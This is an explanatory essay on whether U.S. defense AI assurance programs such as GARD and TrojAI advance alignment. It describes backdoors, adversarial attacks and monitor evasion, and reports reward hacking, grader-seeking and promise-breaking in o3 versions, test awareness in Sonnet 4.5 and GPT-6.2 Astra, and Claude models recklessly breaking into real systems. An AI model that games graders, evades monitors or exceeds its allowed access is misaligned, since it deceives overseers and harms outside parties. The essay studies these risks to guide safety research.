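# Whether Defense-Funded AI Assurance Research Advances the Alignment of Advanced AI

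## Defense AI assurance programs and the alignment problem

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required in its intended use. Since 2016, U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have run a series of research programs on it. The teams they funded have built defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, searched trained models for hidden backdoors, made systems that explain their decisions to users, and tried to prove properties of neural networks mathematically. AI alignment, by contrast, means making an AI system pursue the objectives its developers or operators intend. Alignment researchers worry most about very capable systems that pursue other objectives.

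Whether assurance research also advances alignment is disputed, partly because the methods overlap more than the problems do. In *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue that many of the same methods apply to a model that an adversary has sabotaged and to a model that has learned the wrong objective in training. They also argue that misalignment can arise without an adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. People who focus on the shared methods will expect much more of the defense work to carry over than people who focus on the different causes.

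People also disagree about this research because of its purpose. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funds assurance partly because a lack of assurance limits military use of AI. DARPA (2020) described limited trust in machines that learn as an obstacle to their broad adoption in critical defense roles. Research that removes this obstacle may reduce the number of faulty systems in service, but it may also lead the military to deploy many more systems.

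### Assurance, reliability and alignment

Assurance work needs a written standard of good behavior against which to judge a system. DARPA (2017) promised that Assured Autonomy, its program on driverless vehicles and similar machines, would produce tools to show that a system can satisfy "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Much of the evidence concerns reliability. A reliable system does its task correctly and consistently under the conditions its makers built it for. For example, an image classifier that recognizes a truck in sunshine and in fog is more reliable than one that recognizes it only in sunshine.

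Alignment concerns which task the system is doing. CNAS uses the word narrowly, for AI that pursues its intended objectives. Some writers also ask whether those objectives are good for society. CNAS points out that the glossary of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office instead treats alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs. An official who relied on that definition could check a model's answers for acceptable values without asking what objective had produced them.

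An AI system can be reliable or aligned without being both. A robot that goes to the right box but keeps dropping it is aligned but unreliable. A misaligned system may be very reliable, pursuing the wrong goal every time.

### Two ways to learn the wrong objective, and one ordinary fault

Both standard examples of misalignment come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Reward hacking means scoring well on that training signal in a way its designers did not intend. CNAS illustrates it with an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be holding the object. This was easier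 than grasping it, and because the feedback depended on what was visible on screen, the watchers approved and training strengthened the movement. CNAS expects the same of models that write code, which may learn to pass automated checks through loopholes instead of writing correct programs.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations, which can happen even when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same movements and earned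 the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent tended to miss it and continue to the end of the level.

The researchers distinguished goal misgeneralization from incompetence. If the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end, they counted a failure of capability. If it missed the coin but still reached the end, they counted goal misgeneralization. The second is a goal-level failure because the agent still dodges enemies as well as before but pursues the wrong objective.

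More varied training reduces misgeneralization. When Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, agents misgeneralized less often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that modest variety was enough. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But the experimenters already knew which two goals the training had to distinguish, and nobody has a complete list of the goals that would fit a general-purpose model's training equally well.

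On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the computer's arithmetic. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into a real number, but its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the time since the last restart.

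After one hour, the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the area of sky the radar searched by about 7 meters. The shift grew to 55 meters after 8 hours and 137 meters after about 20 hours, when the target fell outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by 0.3433 seconds and its search area had shifted by 687 meters. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The Army had received Israeli data about the drift two weeks earlier and had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

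The Patriot's objective was correct, and better arithmetic fixed the fault. Greater capability does not fix a system that has learned the wrong goal. A CoinRun agent with faster reactions would only reach the wrong end of the level more often, and CNAS makes the same point about a targeting system that has learned to select the wrong targets. Diagnosis also differs. Israeli data alerted the Army to the Patriot's error, and the auditors could later confirm the Army's explanation by examining the program's written instructions. A neural network has no comparable list of instructions, since its behavior comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

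Both misaligned systems and systems with ordinary faults can fail under conditions their designers did not plan for. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours at one site, and it failed when used outside those conditions. CNAS adds that a misaligned system is more likely to compound its errors, because all its actions serve the same wrong goal, and more likely to resist correction. Its example, a hypothetical logistics program, makes this claim plausible but does not show how often it would hold.

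Neither the robotic arm nor the CoinRun agent had any representation of what its developers intended. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are trained on enormous amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and deception. CNAS therefore takes seriously the possibility that such a model could recognize a mismatch between its objective and the intended one, and conceal it. If a model did this, good behavior in a test would be weak evidence that it would behave well later.

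Defense agencies now use some of this vocabulary. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide to research challenges for universities, distinguishes classic software bugs from "failures of intent" and names misspecified and misgeneralized goals as causes of the latter.

### The programs

Five programs make up most of the public record. DARPA ran three of them alone and shares AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of academic research in computing. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran the fifth.

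| Program | Agency | Dates | Stated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) | DARPA | 2017 to 2021 | AI systems cannot explain their decisions to the people who use them |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced August 2017; still running in January 2020 | Machines that learn come without guarantees of safe and correct operation |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | Announced February 2019; four-year team effort | Attackers can deceive models, and each defense stops only particular attacks |
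| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | IARPA | Call for proposals May 2019; work from 2020 to 2024 | A finished model may contain hidden malicious behavior |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Announced June 2026; running | Companies neglect national security problems that lack a quick commercial payoff |

The XAI dates come from XAITK, the site for the program's software toolkit. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, program manager David Gunning (2017) framed the problem as questions a user might ask a machine, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" For Assured Autonomy, the difficulty was the amount of testing needed to show that a system is safe. DARPA judged that just comparing a driverless vehicle's accident rate with that of human drivers would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. It also had little confidence in simulation where accidents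 are rare and very costly.

GARD and TrojAI both address deliberate attacks on AI systems. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a stop sign with small visual alterations, which a car's software read as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Intel, which led one GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described the work as a four-year effort. TrojAI addresses attacks made earlier, while a model is being built or passed along. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but labels anyone wearing a certain military patch a civilian. Tests that didn't include the patch would not reveal the trojan.

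IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not the Defense Department, and it set up TrojAI to protect AI that the intelligence agencies use. TrojAI still belongs with the defense programs because it is the main government program on one of the four research lines, military buyers face the same threat it studied, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the AI Forge research forum, lists IARPA as a sponsor alongside the armed services.

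AI Forge is broader than its predecessors and covers interpretability (understanding the internal computations behind a model's behavior), control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's announcement of AI Forge (2026) describes 15 research challenges, which the agency drew up with frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

### How a program runs

In a CSIS interview, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the office behind XAI and GARD, explained how DARPA programs usually begin. Most ideas come from program managers, who serve limited terms, rather than from above. A manager identifies a gap in what the military can do or understand, then funds researchers to work on particular problems within it. Turek contrasted this with simply seeding a field with money, even when DARPA aims to create a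 new research community.

The formal call for proposals is called a "broad agency announcement". Around the time the agency releases it, the agency holds a proposers' day, where the manager explains the problem to companies and universities. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at one such event, outlined the scope, test problems, evaluation method, milestones and deliverables, so applicants knew much about how DARPA would judge them before they started writing. IARPA held the proposers' day for TrojAI on February 26, 2019, released the call on May 2, took proposals until July 25, and started work in 2020.

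Agencies call the winning teams performers. TrojAI had four lead performers: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, with university groups working under them. Separate organizations, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, did the testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two groups worked together. For each round, the testers built a collection of models, some clean and some with trojans. Performers wrote software to tell them apart, the testers ran it on models they had kept back, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that was also open to outsiders. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and had reached large language models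 by April 2024. IARPA extended the program in 2022 and added the task of removing trojans once they were found.

The Defense Department sorts its research and development budget into eight codes by how close the work is to use (Sargent 2022, *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*). Code 6.1 is basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. Code 6.2 is applied research, directed at a recognized need. Code 6.3 is advanced technology development, which builds components and tests them in realistic settings. Codes 6.4 and above mostly fund prototypes, complete systems and their upkeep. In fiscal 2024 the department had about $2.6 billion for 6.1 and $7.6 billion for 6.2, out of $148 billion in total, according to NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

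Nearly all of DARPA's funding falls under 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. The agency therefore has to pass its results to someone else before they reach regular use, a step it calls transition. Turek described two routes. DARPA can give tools to another part of the Pentagon, as it did with some of GARD's tools, which went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It can also release tools openly for companies to develop, and the military may later buy the technology back as a commercial product. DARPA released GARD's testbed, datasets and other tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021).

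AI Forge follows a faster schedule. Each project lasts 12 months, and the organizers expect to issue a new call about every six months. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, sends out the calls, and a governing council chooses which university teams may pitch in person and which of those receive an award. Each project ends with a demonstration to the council. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million per project, not counting computing costs. In August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

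## The arguments for and against transfer

Transfer means using a result from defense-funded assurance work to reduce misalignment risk in advanced AI. The main argument for expecting transfer is that defense agencies and alignment researchers both worry about rare failures, where a system that works almost all the time does something terrible on an unusual input. If both groups face the same mathematical problem, a method one group funds should help the other. The main argument against is that the mathematics requires a measure of bad behavior, which alignment researchers often lack.

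### The worst-case argument

Advanced AI systems will make an enormous number of decisions, and some of their mistakes will be irreversible. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Andrew Critch, 2020) illustrates how rare failures would have to be. Suppose a risky operation, such as a company deploying an AI system in a new setting, happens a million times. To be just 55% sure that none of the million ends in catastrophe, one must be about 99.99994% sure that each one will not. A tester would need roughly five million trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence.

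Ordinary training does not aim at this target. Write θ for a model's learned numbers, x for an input, and ℓ(θ, x) for the loss, a score of how badly the model behaves on that input. Training lowers the average loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(\theta, x)]$$

Here D is the distribution of training inputs. Someone who fears a catastrophe cares about the worst-case loss:

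$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{x \in X}\, \ell(\theta, x)$$

Here X is the set of all inputs the model could meet in use.

A model's average loss can be low even when its worst-case loss is high. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except on one input in a million, where it fails catastrophically, with a loss of 1. Its average loss is 0.000001 and its worst-case loss is 1. A training run that samples 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the bad one. If the bad input belongs to X but never occurs in D, sampling from D will never find it.

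Researchers have three main tools for addressing the worst case. In adversarial training, a person or a program searches for inputs with high loss and adds them to the training data. Every bad input the search finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds nothing proves very little, since bad inputs it missed may still occur naturally or be found by an enemy. Verification aims to prove that the loss stays below some limit for every input in a stated set, which is hard for large networks and requires a precise definition of what counts as bad. Interpretability may reveal the conditions under which a model would change its behavior before anyone has found an input that meets them. It can also guide an adversarial search.

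DARPA and IARPA have funded versions of all three through GARD, TrojAI, Assured Autonomy and XAI. On this view, the agencies were funding alignment tools before they used the word "alignment".

Alignment researchers have adapted the worst-case goal to make it easier to achieve. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in asking for a model that "always behaves acceptably, and achieves a high reward on average". Such a model may perform poorly on a strange input as long as it does nothing catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that holds up against adversaries, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

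Wrong goals might also be easier to find than ordinary faults. Training builds a model's competence, so a model that competently pursues a wrong goal must be using parts of the network that training has exercised. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran and jumped toward the wall on every training level. Researchers could look for a wrong goal while the model handles ordinary training data, whereas a random fault might leave no trace there. But "go right" and "get the coin" produce the same movements in training, so researchers would have to tell them apart inside the network. The argument also weakens if a model can combine old skills in new ways when it is far from its training data.

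### Critch's ratings

Critch's arithmetic makes robustness sound essential, yet Critch gave research on it one of the lowest scores. The essay rates ten research areas by how much further contributions would help existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing outcomes as bad as human extinction or worse. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Four of the areas bear on assurance or alignment:

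| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to cope with conditions that differ from its training. Critch scored it low because progress would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner, and because researchers in the field seldom think at length about society and so miss the consequences of what they help to build. Critch scored interpretability high partly because it is among the areas that Critch thinks already make regulation easier. In Critch's view, governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible, so research can help by showing that a demand is feasible.

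These scores are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear. The ten areas do not include adversarial robustness, trojan detection or verification. Critch also separates existential safety from alignment. Preference learning, which tries to learn what people want so that a machine can pursue it, also scored 1, although Critch agrees that it helps alignment. Critch thinks the largest share of the danger comes from problems other than individual systems with the wrong objectives, such as interactions among many systems and institutions. A reader who thinks misaligned individual systems are the main danger could accept all of Critch's reasoning and still value robustness much more highly.

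Christiano disagreed with Critch in the comments, describing robustness research as basically the study of how to test that a system will always have some property when testers can check for it only during training. Christiano thought that many people attribute much of the expected harm from AI to behavior that developers would have recognized as a problem if it had appeared in training. If they are right, most of the work is finding the rare inputs that trigger such behavior, and assurance research can help a lot. It can help much less if the dangerous behavior would have looked fine to the people scoring it.

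### The missing loss

Both formulas contain a loss that someone has to define, which is possible for many defense problems. If a car's software reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit, everyone agrees that it made an error. Nobody can score "gave sound strategic advice" in the same way, so developers rely on a grader, which may be a person, a set of automatic checks or another model, and hope that its approval matches what they want.

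Alignment researchers have long treated this as a separate problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accident risks by source and gave the wrong objective function its own category. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler divides alignment into two parts and credits the division to Christiano. The first is oversight, the difficulty of judging whether an action was good, and the second is minimizing catastrophes. Worst-case methods belong to the second part, and they need oversight to identify what to minimize.

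A short inequality shows how much they leave undone. Let ℓ be the loss the grader measures, and let ℓ* be the loss that captures what people actually want. For any model, taking each maximum over all inputs in X:

$$\max \ell^{*} \;\le\; \max \ell \;+\; \max\,(\ell^{*} - \ell)$$

Adversarial training and verification reduce the first term on the right. Neither reduces the last term, which is the largest amount by which the grader underrates harm. People watching OpenAI's robotic arm through a camera rated it well whenever it blocked the view convincingly. A proof that they would approve in every case would have certified this trick. More intensive training can even increase the last term, because it favors whatever behavior the grader overrates.

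The objection applies more to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the training levels were too similar. A search over other levels would have exposed the wrong goal, and the existing reward would have scored the resulting behavior correctly. Part of the alignment problem therefore has the same form as the problem GARD worked on. But this part is small if most of what people want from general-purpose models is hard to score.

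People who favor the worst-case approach can answer that avoiding catastrophe requires only an alarm that recognizes the worst outcomes, not a complete ℓ*. A grader too crude to compare two essays might still detect a model deleting a hospital's records. This answer works when a single action is visibly terrible, but less well when the harm is spread over many actions that each look harmless. CNAS describes a model that helps to build its successors by generating training data, writing training code and evaluating the results. If misaligned, it could produce data that reinforces its own tendencies or miss warning signs in the next model. The problem could then pass from one generation to the next, and an alarm that checks outputs one at a time might never detect it.

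### When the model is the attacker

Research on attacks, including GARD and TrojAI, usually assumes an outside attacker. With misalignment, the pressure on a test or grader may instead come from the model itself or from the training process that shapes it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most alignment plans use helper models to train or check a main model, and that these plans fail if the main model exploits the helpers. The essay distinguishes the main model's ability to exploit a helper from its incentive to do so. When a helper supplies the training score, training rewards the main model for exploiting it. A tool that only inspects the finished model creates no direct incentive, although some pressure returns if developers use its results to decide whether to continue a training run. A model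 with long-term aims and an understanding of its situation might try to deceive even a single final check, but it would know little about the check and could not practice against it. The essay subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and low to medium for auditing tools.

FAR.AI is mostly concerned about the graders and monitors that developers rely on, because an aligned main model that outsiders can fool would not necessarily be dangerous. Defense research on robustness, however, usually protects the deployed system, such as a vehicle or an image classifier. The same techniques would do more for alignment if researchers used them to strengthen graders and monitors.

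As CNAS notes, a sabotaged model and a misaligned one may behave much alike, so anyone who has to contain such a model can often ignore the cause. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. The team gets powers the model might have, such as sending emails or opening code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards would miss. The exercise is useful whether an enemy or ordinary training made the model disloyal. Knowing a model's training data and methods also helps address both sabotage and misalignment, so CNAS wants better cryptographic tools that would let developers prove claims about the data and methods without revealing trade secrets.

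Guarding a model and vetting its suppliers can keep saboteurs out, but a trustworthy developer with a secure supply chain can still train a misaligned model. Problems caused by training are also harder to correct. CNAS cites an Anthropic study of models that had learned to reward hack. Standard safety training made them appear aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but they remained misaligned on other tasks.

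Testing can also make misbehavior harder to detect. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can sometimes find an intention to deceive in it. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalize such reasoning, developers may train models to stop writing it down without removing the misbehavior. Scanning a finished model for a backdoor does not change the backdoor, but developers who train against the result of an alignment test may teach the next model to hide what the test detects.

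### Reward-seeking without an adversary

CoinRun and the robotic arm involved small systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for an unwanted aim, reward-seeking, in versions of o3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for misaligned behavior. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

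Such a model is hard to identify. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that shares their intentions. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred some feature f while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy shows the feature, G is the grader and D is the rival authority, the measure is:

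$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version used documents about only one authority and didn't work, because models took that authority's preference as a clue to what the others wanted. The researchers checked the final version on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the final version identified the right authority each time.

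They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, the features were neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more as the run went on, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

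Nobody had attacked or sabotaged these models, so the result supports CNAS's claim that training can produce misalignment without an adversary. It is unclear how common the effect is. The versions had no safety training, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the researchers could not rule out that something else in the documents favored one authority. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

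Varied training is a standard remedy, but it may fail where reward-seeking does occur. It taught CoinRun agents to find the coin because "go right" stopped earning the reward. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants earns the reward in every environment, so adding environments gives training nothing to penalize. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many settings. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can begin as a very improbable way of reasoning and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

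Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If so, developers face a trade-off, because varied training prevents one kind of wrong goal but encourages another.

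### Models that recognize tests

Worst-case methods that search for bad inputs work only if testers can observe the bad behavior those inputs cause. This is harder if a model can tell it is being tested. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of a possible test more than 80% of the time on some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing the test.

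The trend has continued in OpenAI's November 2026 models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes the safety report, in which OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also encountered this problem. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Partly for this reason, they taught their models about the grader through training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

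Outside attackers do not pose this difficulty in the same form, because a red team can copy their methods and see whether a defense holds. When the team tests the model's own behavior, it can make the test look more like ordinary use, but the model is still being tested. Of the three worst-case tools, adversarial search is affected most, because it relies on what the model does while people watch. A mathematical proof covers every input in its stated set, whether or not the model recognizes a test. Interpretability can examine the model's internals instead of relying on its visible behavior, as in Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 4.5.

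### Three questions for each research line

How much transfers therefore depends on the method. Three questions help to sort the methods:

- Does it address wrong goals, or only bad inputs?
- Does it work without knowing the trigger or having a full specification?
- Does it work on frontier models?

A method addresses wrong goals if it could flag a system that performs competently and nobody has tampered with. A method that only blocks bad inputs may still help indirectly, for instance by protecting a grader from the model it scores.

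Triggers and specifications matter because a developer who could list every dangerous situation and describe the right behavior in each would already have solved most of the problem. Some methods require a complete description of correct behavior, while others need only a way to detect catastrophe.

A technique that works on an image classifier may not transfer to a frontier model, because it may be too slow or too imprecise for a far larger network. Frontier models may also recognize when they are being tested, which small classifiers do not do.

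The questions apply to a recent case. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

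The incidents involved both a false input and a model that was not careful enough. The testers made the false statement about the simulation by mistake, so defenses like GARD's against deceptive inputs from attackers would have had little to detect. A more careful model would have stopped as the evidence accumulated, and making models more careful is an alignment problem.

Nobody knew the trigger in advance. A rule such as "stay inside the test environment" was easy to write, but the models had false information about where that environment ended. The scoring didn't help either, because cybersecurity tests generally reward a model for breaking into its target, so a break-in could earn the same score whether the target was simulated or real. An alarm for catastrophe would have worked better, since anyone who saw a malicious package appear in a public repository could have recognized the harm.

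These were frontier models, and they mistook the real world for a test, the opposite of the mistake evaluators usually fear. Interpretability might have shown whether the models represented their surroundings as real. Monitoring their reasoning might also have caught the problem, since Anthropic found no concealment. The simplest safeguard was to check the network connection, which requires no understanding of the model and works for models of any size. This check would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have made the models less reckless.

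## Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep performing correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. GARD was the main defense program studying it. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, whose mistakes have little to do with goals. Robustness could matter more for alignment in the models that developers use to score and check other models.

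### Why small changes fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers first described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013.

Suppose a model looks at 1,000 pixels, each recorded as a number above or below average brightness. It multiplies every number by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it answers "truck". One picture scores 0.3. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.05 darkens all of them by that amount, and the score falls by

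$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

The new score is −0.2, so the decision flips. Each pixel contributed only 0.0005 to the drop, but all 1,000 pushed the same way.

Random noise of the same size would almost never do this. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.016. A fall of 0.3 would be 19 standard deviations from the mean. Someone who tested the model with random noise for years would conclude that it was safe. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for proposals, excluded general noise robustness because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce.

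### Adversarial training

Madry and colleagues (2017) wrote adversarial training, the standard defense, as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here f is the model, θ its learned parameters, x an image, y the correct label, and δ a change from the permitted set S. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change that raises the loss L the most, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding a model that keeps the loss low despite that change. The formula is a compromise between average and worst-case loss. It takes the worst case over small changes to each image but averages over images, so it gives little protection for an image unlike any in training.

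Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it. The program finds which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any pixel past the limit, and repeats. It then trains the model on the altered picture with the original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps and a limit of 8/255, or eight levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. They estimated that each training iteration took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

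In the truck example, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.05 times the sum of the weights. The weights sum to 10, so the largest possible drop is 0.5. A model that put a weight of 0.1 on just 20 reliable pixels would have weights summing to 2, and the attacker could lower its score by only 0.1. If that model also scored the picture at 0.3, the attack would not change its answer. But it would ignore 980 pixels that carried some information, so it might do worse on unaltered pictures. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures a "robustness tax". One leading defense from 2022 scored 84% on unaltered pictures, a level that ordinary models had reached four years earlier.

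### Certified robustness

A certified defense proves that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the network's answer, a guarantee that adversarial training does not provide. Some methods prove this by tracking bounds through the network layer by layer. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, which makes it easier to use on large models.

The procedure is simple. Make many copies of the picture, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classify them all, and return the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if the top answer has probability p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can overturn it:

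$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and R is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. If one answer is the most common by a wide margin among the noisy copies of one picture, it must also be the most common among those of the other.

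With σ = 1, the noise typically moves the truck model's score by 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.316. About 83% of noisy copies stay above zero, which gives R ≈ 0.95. Darkening every pixel by 0.05 is a change of length 1.58, more than R, so the certificate correctly doesn't cover that attack. Darkening every pixel by 0.03 is a change of length 0.95 and brings the score exactly to zero. For a linear model, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, but for a neural network it is usually smaller.

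In practice the guarantee is statistical, since p is estimated from a sample, and it takes many runs of the model for each picture. The certified changes are small. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture, alters each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level. Later methods did better by removing the noise before classifying. According to FAR.AI, one of them certified 77.8% of ImageNet pictures at one radius but only 54.6% at three times that radius, at a time when the best ordinary model got 91% of unaltered pictures right. A certificate also covers only the kind of change it measures, so it doesn't cover most stickers and rotations.

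### What GARD set out to do and built

DARPA intended GARD to produce more general defenses than these. In its call for proposals, it objected that adversarial training was slow and protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. It asked for a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests. Every team building defenses had to cover still images and either audio or video. At least one test in each phase had to involve the physical world, for example with stickers on a street sign.

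DARPA also set numerical targets. Let N be a model's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy when attacked without a defense, M its accuracy when attacked with the new defense, and B the same with an existing defense. Two ratios measured success:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

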